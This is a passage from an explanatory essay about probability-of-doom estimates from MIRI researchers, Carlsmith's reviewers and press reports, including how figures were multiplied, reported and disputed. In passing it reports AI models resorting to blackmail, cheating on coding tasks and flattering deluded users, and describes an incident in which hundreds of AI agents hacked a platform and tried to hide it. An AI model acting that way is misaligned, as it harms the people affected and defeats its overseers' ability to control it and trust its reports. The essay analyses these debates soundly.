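Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also reviewed the report, gave figures that show a bigger difference:

0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.44, or 44 percent.

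But his overall probability was 65 percent. He said in a comment on Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his actual view was more pessimistic than the product of his step estimates, partly because of the multi-stage fallacy.

People with low estimates also got lower numbers by multiplying the premises than by estimating the overall risk directly. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He accepted that having so many steps might have biased him downwards, and Carlsmith agreed that this could happen. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, while their overall estimate was 1 percent.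 Multiplying medians is only a rough check, but the difference is in the direction Soares would predict.

None of these cases shows that the higher number was right. People also overrate detailed stories when they judge them as a whole, because they don't notice how many separate things have to happen. The comparisons suggest that the fallacy's effect is too small to explain most of the gap. Garfinkel's direct guess was about five times the product of his step-by-step estimates, and the superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of theirs. A fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's 5 percent to about 25 percent, well short of 77. Soares said the gap was large enough to imply real disagreement about the premises.

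#### When a claim really has several steps

Carlsmith had raised the possibility of such biases in his own report. But he argued that some claims require many things to happen, and that people should estimate those things separately. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating this as a single event would hide how unlikely it is. He thought the skill was to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and to make anything that affects several steps a separate premise.

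He thought three steps were close to the minimum for AI. Someone has to build the systems, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and lose control. A reasonable person could be uncertain about each step for different reasons. For instance, the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well governments respond. Carlsmith saw a few things that might link his premises, including very rapid progress in AI, general incompetence and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

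This is a good defence of the three-premise version, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's numbers were free of the bias. He had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the different versions, so getting about 5 percent from both wasn't an independent check. He acknowledged that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and that the shorter versions might not do much to remove any bias.

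Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument positively, as a case for humanity being fine, and got 95 percent. Soares thought this missed the problem. In the rewritten version humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, and uncertainty about each step then pushes the answer up towards survival. He suggested trying an argument in which several things all have to go right, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival would then be

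0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225, or 22.5 percent.

These weren't Soares's own figures. He wanted to show that uncertainty about the steps can make survival look unlikely just as easily as catastrophe.

Carlsmith found this helpful, but he questioned whether humanity really needs all three conditions. For example, a less competent field might still solve an easy problem. The 22.5 percent figure assumes that humanity has no chance of survival if any condition fails. If that chance were 30 percent, the total chance of survival would roughly double, to 46 percent. Both ways of dividing the argument require a judgment about what happens when one of the conditions fails.

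Soares set out his own version of the survival argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares 2022). He argued that survival requires the world to be in a state where someone can use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, to prevent disaster. Researchers also have to solve the technical problem in time, and the organisation that reaches AGI first has to behave well. Each of these conditions has its own long list of requirements. Soares gave an unconditional probability of more than 90 percent for ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes".

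A MIRI researcher had therefore published an unconditional figure above 90 percent three years before the press reports of 2025. Those reports don't necessarily mean that Soares had become more pessimistic since the review, because he had already called 77 percent too low, and a lifetime extends past 2070 for many readers.

Soares also anticipated the complaint that he was making the opposite mistake, by listing many things that must go right and ignoring the links between them. He agreed that they are linked, mainly through how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However long the list gets, that chance can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A commenter noticed that the list left out a crucial assumption, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Bensinger defended the assumption by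 arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. Only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional Go player and the last time a professional beat the best AI.

#### The same dispute in 2025

A critic of Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book used almost the same method as Carlsmith. The critic listed five things that might prevent doom, each with a probability that assumes the others have failed. There was a 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and a 70 percent chance that ordinary training is enough to align them. If it isn't, there was a 70 percent chance that better methods work. The critic gave 60 percent to people shutting AI down after a near miss, and 20 percent to AI being unable to kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the chances that each of these fails gives

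0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent.

By Soares's rule of thumb, someone merely uncertain about five steps would get 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The critic defended the low total partly by arguing that uncertainty compounds across stages, so even a 90 percent chance of failure at each of the five would lead to doom only 59 percent of the time. Soares distrusts this reasoning because it counts ignorance about each step as evidence of safety.

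The steps are also linked. If ordinary training fails to align AI, that suggests alignment is hard, so better methods are more likely to fail as well. Raising the chance that they fail from 30 to 60 percent, and the chance that near misses don't lead to a shutdown from 40 to 70 percent, brings the total to about 9 percent, more than three times as high as before.

But the critic's list does show how much confidence a very high estimate requires. If doom requires all five failures, a total of 95 percent means an average of about 99 percent for each. To be that confident, someone needs either very strong evidence at every step or a single underlying reason to expect all five failures. Soares's reason is mostly that humanity handles problems of this kind badly.

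### What the other reviewers answered

Soares was one of twelve reviewers whose probabilities Open Philanthropy published. Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy had chosen some because they were likely to have well-developed objections, optimistic or pessimistic, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. At least four were philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace). When a commenter was surprised to see no mainstream machine learning researchers, Carlsmith said those researchers' reactions hadn't been the priority.

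The last column below is each reviewer's overall probability divided by their probability that APS systems would become feasible by 2070. It is a rough estimate of how likely they thought catastrophe would be if that happened.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe if they are feasible by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | over 77% | about 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
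| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% (wording unclear) | under 0.001% | under 0.1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

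The median overall probability is just under 3 percent, but high estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo raise the mean to about 17 percent. The reviewers weren't a sample of any wider group, so neither number represents what experts in general believed. Two of the reviews came later than the rest, Lifland's in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023.

Some reviewers were less optimistic than their low totals suggest. Wallace gave 2 percent overall, mainly because he thought there was only a 1 in 10 chance of APS systems by 2070. If they did arrive, he considered catastrophe slightly more likely than Levinstein or Nanda did. The median in the last column is about 10 percent, which is close to Carlsmith's 7 or 8 and far below Soares's 90.

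Aschenbrenner's low estimate came mostly from his confidence that people could correct misaligned systems. He compared such systems with China, which he regarded as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military. He argued that competition usually keeps such agents in check. Soares pictures an AI with a decisive strategic advantage that no competitor could keep in check, so the comparison supports a low estimate only if abilities are spread among many systems of similar strength.

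Lifland shared some of Soares's concerns about the method. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged people to ask whether a particular set of AI systems would take over, when humanity needs to reach a point where nobody can deploy a system that would. One careful developer isn't enough if many groups can build dangerous AI. Lifland estimated the risk at 35 to 40 percent, including AI catastrophes outside Carlsmith's six premises.

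Thorstad's total of 1 in 5 million depends mainly on two low estimates, 0.1 percent for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5 percent for disempowerment. In the review, Thorstad asked for a better argument that AI systems would seek power, then developed that objection in later papers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examined attempts to support the idea mathematically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. If that is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who gives these premises 95 percent. But it doesn't justify 0.1 percent, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a good argument for it.

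## Figures given in interviews and the press

The best-known figures from MIRI researchers are Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent and Soares's "at least 95%", both from newspaper interviews in 2025. Neither has a published breakdown like the one in Soares's review of Carlsmith's report, so readers must infer the event, condition and date each figure refers to from a journalist's sentence or two.

### Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent

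Kevin Roose, who covers technology for the New York Times, opened a profile of Yudkowsky by writing that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 percent. The blogger Currier (2025) quoted the opening and dates the profile to September 12, 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society quoted the same passage, and the Indian newspaper DT Next carried the article under the title *DoomsdAI*.

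Roose doesn't say when that first meeting took place. The two had talked several times in the months before the profile, but they may have first met then or years earlier, so the estimate could be much older than the article.

The figure for Roose's death is also hard to take literally, because anyone in early middle age has more than a 0.5 percent chance of dying of something else within a few years. AI would have to be almost certain to kill Roose before then, but Yudkowsky told Roose that people don't know when the disaster will come. He more likely meant that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone alive when it arrived, which would make the figure conditional on its arrival, though that condition was unstated. Roose paraphrased the remark, so it may also have been a quip.

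By the time of the profile, Yudkowsky no longer wanted to give such figures, and he told Roose, "Stop making up these numbers." Roose writes that Yudkowsky used to predict the arrival of superhuman AI with mathematical precision. Harford (2026), a sceptical economist from outside the field, makes much the same complaint about p(doom) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* corrects Hinton, calling 99.999 percent "an insane degree of confidence", but gives no replacement figure. The same page lists doom probabilities from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Christiano and others, but none from Yudkowsky or Soares. The correction is compatible with a 99.5 percent chance of doom, which would make survival 500 times more likely than a 99.999 percent chance would.

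Hinton doubts these numbers too. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Other writers have treated a figure in this range as Yudkowsky's settled forecast. A book reviewer quoted by Currier put Yudkowsky's prediction "north of 99%" and wondered whether it came from "hysterical monomania" or from unusually thorough engagement with the problem. The reviewer didn't mention a condition in that passage, though the book's claim about extinction has one.

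### Soares's "at least 95%"

Soares gave his figure to The Times of London in the summer of 2025. News outlets in several countries repeated it within days but disagreed about what it referred to.

TASS, the Russian state news agency, covered the interview on August 1 in *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI*. According to TASS, The Times asked Soares about suggestions that AI able to think like a human could emerge within twelve months. TASS then described a scenario in which superintelligence follows and comes to see humanity as a nuisance, and applied the 95 percent figure to that scenario. A day later, the Armenian site PanARMENIAN.Net published *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which gives 95 percent as the probability of extinction "if current trends continue".

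These are different claims. A 95 percent chance of extinction on the current path already includes the chance that the path leads to superintelligence. A 95 percent chance once superintelligence exists does not, so if the current path had an 80 percent chance of leading there, the chance of extinction on it would be

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 76 percent.

The difference is probably small for Soares, who seems to think superintelligence is quite likely to arrive if governments don't intervene. A few weeks later he told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that it probably wouldn't take another 20 years (*Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares 2025). He also said that the timing was very hard to predict, and that it might come that same year or take ten. On either reading, the 95 percent leaves out the chance that governments intervene.

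Soares's exact words are also uncertain. The Armenian site quotes him as saying there is almost no chance of avoiding doom "if we don't veer off our current path", because "we're driving toward a cliff at 100 km/h". *Ex-Google engineer*, from the Ukrainian site dev.ua, has "if we don't change course", and Komersant Ukrainian's *Artificial intelligence will destroy humanity with a 95% probability* has "if we don't turn off the current course". An American speaking to a British newspaper would be unlikely to use kilometres per hour, so these versions are probably translations back into English, and their wording should not be given much weight. The number is more reliable, since three of the four outlets put "at least 95%" in quotation marks.

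All four headlines left out the condition.

| Outlet | Wording in the headline | Condition in the article |
|---|---|---|
| TASS | risk "as high as 95%" | Superintelligence arrives |
| PanARMENIAN.Net | "95% risk of human extinction" | Current trends continue |
| dev.ua | "will destroy humanity with a probability of 95%" | Humanity stays on its current path |
| Komersant Ukrainian | "will destroy humanity with a 95% probability" | Only in Soares's remark about changing course |

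Soares warned about what would happen if nobody changed course, and the headline writers turned this into a forecast of what will happen. Someone who reads only the headline might conclude that trying to prevent it is pointless, which is close to the opposite of Soares's message. TASS also replaced "at least" with "as high as", which turned Soares's minimum into a maximum.

The articles also exaggerated how many people agreed with him. The Armenian and Ukrainian outlets reported that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared Soares's view. But their evidence was a one-sentence statement those people had signed, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and contains no probability. dev.ua also attributed an estimate of 10 to 20 percent within 30 years to the "godfather of AI", Hinton's usual nickname, but called him "Jeffrey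 Nielson". According to TASS, The Times reported that Elon Musk and other well-known figures put the risk at 10 to 20 percent.

### What Soares and his colleagues have said since

In interviews about the book, Soares has mostly expressed his view in words, not numbers. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Spencer Greenberg asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares answered that building it soon, with anything like modern methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that everyone dying was the most likely outcome if anybody built superintelligence. "Death sentence" suggests a probability near 100 percent, but "most likely" is much vaguer. According to Briefly's *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?*, Soares has also called other experts' odds of up to 25 percent "wildly optimistic",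 so his own figure must be well above 25 percent.

His most recent number is the ten-year estimate of more than 50 percent, which he gave in October 2026 to Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. If we combine this with the 95 percent figure, we can estimate how soon Soares expects superintelligence. Assume that 95 percent is his probability of extinction once superintelligence exists, and that nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence. To reach 50 percent within a decade, he would have to give its arrival in that time a probability of at least

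0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53, or 53 percent.

That includes the chance that governments stop it. The calculation is rough because it combines numbers from two interviews more than a year apart, and it is unclear what the earlier number was conditional on.

Soares also told Thompson that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into his 401(k), a workplace pension account, from Google for a decade. Gioino reported this along with Soares's estimate and his statement that he doesn't think the disaster is inevitable. A day later, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) described Soares in its headline as "so sure we're all going to die" and referred in its summary to "the certainty of an AI apocalypse". Both phrases overstate his estimate of "more than 50%". People can stop saving without being certain they will die, and they generally can't pay into a former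 employer's 401(k) anyway.

Soares is very confident that a hostile superintelligence would defeat people if they faced one. He compared this to predicting that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will win a game, without knowing which piece will give checkmate. Whether people will ever face such a superintelligence is a separate question, and he says he is working to prevent it.

Apart from the anonymous survey answers, the public numbers from MIRI employees come mainly from Yudkowsky and Soares. Few others have given numbers under their own names, though Bensinger gave a conditional figure of more than 95 percent in response to Carlsmith's draft.

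Recent news coverage of p(doom) has focused on people at AI companies. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and once worked at MIRI, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this estimate alongside those of Hinton, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but none from current MIRI staff.

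Axios also noted that AI researchers can use 10 percent as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. The public is more likely to hear it as something like an aircraft manufacturer's warning that one in ten flights might crash. This difference matters less for MIRI's much higher figures, because 95 percent sounds alarming to anyone.

### Yudkowsky's record of confident predictions

Ben Garfinkel, whose answers to Carlsmith's premises multiplied to 0.4 percent, argued in a 2022 essay that people were giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates too much weight. He wrote it after Yudkowsky announced that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with dignity, in a post that some readers took for an April Fools' joke. Garfinkel thought the post had a large effect on people despite containing few new arguments, and saw this as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky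 personally.

Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the original arguments, which are both good reasons to defer to him. But Garfinkel also saw a pattern of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky that turned out to be wrong or at least overconfident. In his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky concluded that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade, which Garfinkel thought was strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky now predicts about AI. Garfinkel also argued that in the early 2000s nobody had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast take-off, a sudden leap from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

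One reply was that everyone's early work contains mistakes and it is unfair to judge someone by the equivalent of a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few teenagers conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and then devote years of their careers to stopping it.

Garfinkel later also conceded that he had used the examples that came to mind first and that they might be unrepresentative. He thought he might drop one of them, about Yudkowsky's use of arguments that rational agents must have coherent preferences. He accepted that the essay hadn't properly defended its overall conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

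Another critic argued that a mixed record is to be expected from someone who works on new problems. Most people have no comparable list of errors, the critic said, because they never made large claims, and the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But the critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and recommended deferring to him more on which ideas to take seriously than on exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that being original and being well calibrated are different things, and that by 2022 people in the field already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent.

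For the figures in the press, this exchange favours Garfinkel. Even his critic thought Yudkowsky's exact probabilities were the part least worth deferring to. A small amount of doubt about a forecaster also has a large effect at the top of the scale. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky's judgment on this subject is worthless, and would put the risk at 10 percent in that case. If the listener otherwise accepts his 99.5 percent, the result is

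0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.906, or about 91 percent.

Doing the same with 95 percent gives about 87 percent. For this listener, the tenfold difference in the chance of survival shrinks to less than 1.5-fold. The result is still alarming, so doubts about Yudkowsky's record are a good reason to ignore the difference between 95 and 99.5 percent, but a much weaker reason to believe an estimate of 5 percent.

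The objection applies less directly to Soares, who has his own record, but he relies on many of the same arguments as Yudkowsky, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Soares also points to predictions that optimists got wrong. He told Bateman that people used to assure MIRI that nobody would connect an advanced AI to the internet and that only trained gatekeepers could talk to it. Developers instead put their systems online as soon as they could. This supports his low opinion of how carefully people handle AI, on which he based much of his estimate in the Carlsmith review, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

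### Whether anything could count against the forecasts

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the essay in response to people who say their work will destroy the world. They want testable predictions from the theory about existing AI systems, and don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an example of a hostile superintelligence.

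According to the book, training gives AI systems strange preferences that only partly overlap with what developers want. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of evidence, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all recognisably human, so these cases fit the theory that AI systems have human drives better than the theory that their drives are alien. They added that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

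Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train their systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that anyone could dismiss any good behaviour this way. For example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Soares had defended his position in the Clearer Thinking interview a month earlier. He argued that an AI with good values and an AI with strange drives would both behave well in training, so we can't tell from good behaviour there which one we have. He compared this to early humans, whose taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily until they invented junk food. In his view, people should look for cases where the two kinds of AI would behave differently. His example was a chatbot that, when asked, correctly says a person showing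 signs of psychosis should get some sleep, but tells an actual user in that state that they are the chosen one.

This is a reasonable answer to the cookie example, because the colleague hasn't gone through a process designed to make them look generous. But it also limits how much confidence Soares can get from observation. If friendly behaviour is equally likely under both theories, seeing it doesn't change the odds. Someone who starts at even odds and thinks the strange failures are three times as likely if Soares is right would end up at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes a combined ratio of 19, so most of the remaining confidence would have to come from theory.

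Barnett and colleagues think the theory is weak as well. Soares relies heavily on his comparison between AI training and evolution, but they argue that evolution can only adjust the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, while developers directly adjust every connection in an artificial neural network. They consider training more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest is wrong will very probably think so too.

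Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning superintelligence. They argue that engineers made cars and planes safe by fixing problems in one version after another, and that OpenAI's models became much more obedient in the same way. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer humanity. Soares accepted in the Bateman interview that people might recover from some early losses of control, but he thinks there is a threshold beyond which they couldn't, and that nobody knows where it is. This disagreement is close to his dispute with Carlsmith about warning shots.

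Another reader of the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AI systems are much more capable, so its absence today proves little, and complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in experiments, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial. A different reader thought the dispute over alien preferences was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too. This reader gave up part of the book's argument but kept its conclusion.

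In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done. Gioino reports that Soares found this encouraging, since people could now see for themselves some of what he had been warning about, and the hack did no lasting damage that anyone knows of. The hack provided some of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues had found lacking, and it makes it harder to argue that AI systems don't scheme in practice. But it doesn't show that the agents had alien goals or would have wanted to kill anyone, and people noticed in time to respond, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

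The doom probabilities vary in how testable they are. Soares's ten-year figure will expire in October 2036. If humanity is still here then, someone who gave doom 55 percent will have assigned 45 percent to what happened, and a sceptic who gave doom 5 percent will have assigned 95 percent, which favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 2. Soares's 95 percent is harder to test because it applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. If that happens and everyone survives, however, the evidence against his figure will be stronger, favouring the same sceptic by a factor of 19. Yudkowsky made a bet with a deadline in 2017, but his 99.5 percent has no deadline or stated condition, so it would be compatible with any number of years in which nothing happened.

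## MIRI's objections to a single figure, and the replies

Several people at MIRI object to the idea of p(doom) before giving a figure. Max Harms told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he hated p(doom) as a meme. Then, in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), he put the chance of doom above 80 percent and probably below 95 if humanity continues on its current trajectory. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team, speaking for himself, asked to split the question in two. In Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), he put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 percent. He said the chance of disaster was probably over 90 percent if a superintelligence built with current methods appeared tomorrow.

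### Disasters that people could prevent

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a single probability "defeatist" and prefers several, each assuming a different response by society. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't.

Suppose two people both say 80 percent. One of them thinks the risk is 80 percent whether or not governments ban superintelligence. The other thinks a ban would cut the risk from 95 percent to 20, but sees only a 20 percent chance of one:

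0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80, or 80 percent.

The first person has no reason to support a ban, while the second has a very strong one.

MIRI's figures mostly resemble the second person's. Soares gave 95 percent on the assumption that nobody changes course, and Harms stressed that his range was "conditional on charging forth". Stewart said that most of his optimism came from the possibility that people won't build superintelligence. If we take his figure for current methods as 95 percent, and assume nearly all the danger comes from building superintelligence that way, his overall range implies a 63 to 95 percent chance that somebody will build it with current methods. Much of the width of his range would then come from uncertainty about what people will do.

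Shapira's estimate was 50 percent, which he said already included the chance of a pause. If he agreed with Harms that charging ahead was about 90 percent likely to end in doom, and thought a pause would remove the danger, he would reach 50 percent by putting the chance of charging ahead at about 56 percent. Their figures could therefore differ by 40 points even if they agreed about the technology.

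When Shapira pressed Stewart for one number, Stewart said 75 percent. But Shapira had asked about a different event, that in a couple of decades the future would hold less value than the past. That doesn't require AI to kill everyone.

The website also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If most people who give high figures think disaster is preventable, but everyone else hears them saying that it isn't, nobody may try to prevent it. The headlines that dropped Soares's condition probably made this misunderstanding more likely. Dario Amodei made a similar charge against MIRI's side of the debate in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he defined "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable. Stewart replied that he would just be relaxing if he believed that. He accepted that telling people nothing can be done would be harmful, but denied that people were saying this.

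Harms goes further and doubts that probability makes sense for a situation people control. This seems too strong. Readers on the forum LessWrong have replied that even one person's best or worst efforts barely change the chance of an international treaty, so that person can forecast a treaty much like any other event. Harms's point applies better to a head of government, or to a large group deciding what to do together.

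It also applies to low figures. The critic who reached 2.6 percent by multiplying five steps counted a global ban among the ways that superintelligence might never be built, so the figure depends partly on a ban and is no argument against one. In a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms called "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take.

Giving separate figures for separate conditions avoids this confusion but can create another. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thought a figure for "present techniques" would overstate the risk, because techniques will change, and expected people to quote it as a forecast for the current trajectory. Stewart's figure of over 90 percent is open to this objection because he imagined a superintelligence appearing tomorrow. Harms's range is less open to it because it is for the current trajectory, which includes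 any later improvements in techniques.

Harms himself expects methods to change. He gives a less than 70 percent chance that developers building superintelligence will make meaningful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI systems on people's ratings. The commenter is right that a figure for present techniques describes a hypothetical case, but the real risk could be higher or lower, because new methods could be harder or easier to make safe.

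### Numbers that don't come from numbers

Yudkowsky objected to invented probabilities long before p(doom) became popular. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he advised against turning a gut feeling into what looks like a numerical probability. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He accepted that the laws of probability always apply, but doubted that people do better by putting figures on their feelings. For example, someone trying to catch a ball does better relying on the brain's built-in abilities than calculating a probability for each place it might land.

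His main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. A conference speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety analysis was wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if it was, for a combined chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky would have accepted this reasoning in words, but he thought the numbers made it seem more authoritative than it was. He also thought they made it seem that a better physics paper could settle the matter, although anyone can say "maybe the analysis is wrong" about any paper. He preferred to debate the general rule of banning experiments whenever the arguments for their safety are not certain.

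By this standard, 99.5 percent is a poor number unless Yudkowsky based it on a calculation he didn't share. Soares's 77 percent is only a little better, because the three probabilities he multiplied were themselves judgments. One reader of the 2008 essay argued that making up the inputs and multiplying them is still better than making up the result. That is a fair defence of Soares's review, since Carlsmith could see which inputs he disagreed with and say why.

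Yudkowsky explained in the essay that he wrote "probably" instead of "95%" because the number would look silly. But he also gave a 75 percent probability that the speaker's side would have made up the same figures whatever physicists had published. The 75 percent was almost certainly a joke, but one reader still found it useful because they had assumed Yudkowsky was surer than that.

The essay also suggests why Yudkowsky and Soares object to 99.999 percent. Yudkowsky decided that he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. A forecaster who says 99.999 percent is claiming to be wrong once in 100,000 such forecasts. Even 99.5 percent means being wrong only once in 200, which is still a lot to claim about a technology nobody has built.

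In his later thread against p(doom), which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, Yudkowsky adds that most people lack the calibration training needed to give a meaningful number. (A calibrated person's 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time.) He says he doesn't force his own intuitions into such terms because that may distort them. He also thinks people use the figure like an astrological sign, to show who they are, and that two people with the same number may have completely different pictures of the future.

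One commenter on the post disagreed, and thought it reasonable to ask for someone's probability of AI takeover and "crazy" never to give one when discussing the risk, especially for someone as opinionated and, in the commenter's view, overconfident as Yudkowsky. This objection is hard to answer because MIRI's claim that extinction is the expected outcome already implies a probability. The commenter also thought the most valuable numbers were conditional on how misaligned AI turns out to be and what people do about it. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, since his thread also asks for the probability of doom conditional on people's actions.

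Another commenter pointed out that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. For example, Soares's 95 percent and his ten-year estimate together imply a rough forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, which a phrase like "death sentence" does not. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008 that numbers make this kind of check possible, though he warned that finding an inconsistency doesn't show how to fix it.

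A reply to this comment compared a probability to an average. Two people whose lists of numbers both average seven may assume they agree, even if the lists have no numbers in common. Harms makes a more precise version of this complaint. He told Shapira that someone trying to learn from him should ask how far the evidence had moved him, because his final probability also depends on his earlier beliefs. Suppose two people see evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by nine. One who started at 50 percent ends at 90, and one who started at 10 percent ends at 50. Their final figures are 40 points apart even though they agree about the evidence.

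So a MIRI figure is a poor guide to how much its author's evidence should change anyone else's mind. In his reply to the critic, Harms wrote that a non-expert who finishes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as pessimistic as its authors is probably making a mistake. He attributes their pessimism to years of failing to find solutions, an experience that one short book can't give a reader. The warning is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check most of the confidence behind a figure like 95 percent. They can accept it only by trusting the authors' judgment, which Garfinkel warned against.

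Giving a range reduces false precision. Stewart said he gave one to make clear that he wasn't measuring anything. Neel Nanda, whose probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiplied to 9 percent, later refused to give an interviewer a figure. He said he wasn't confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

### The question Yudkowsky would ask instead

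Yudkowsky suggested replacing p(doom) with the question "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Commenters found this no clearer. One of them, 1a3orn, asked whose policy he meant, since it could be a United Nations treaty, a rule from US regulators, or something the heads of the leading AI companies would follow. 1a3orn added that the answer depends on a person's hidden assumptions about AI as much as a probability does.

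Someone else asked how safe a policy would have to make the world, since none could bring the risk to zero. A defender of the question answered that a person who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that replacing it will work. The next reply was that fixing a door is much easier than forecasting, and that nobody in 1920 would have learned much by asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

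Attempts to restate the question used different standards of safety. In one version, the policy had to make AI no longer civilisation's top priority. In another, it had to keep the risk from AI no higher than the risk from nuclear war. A commenter also remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that brought the probability of doom down to 50 percent, but couldn't find the source. The question needs a probability to make sense, whichever standard he has in mind.

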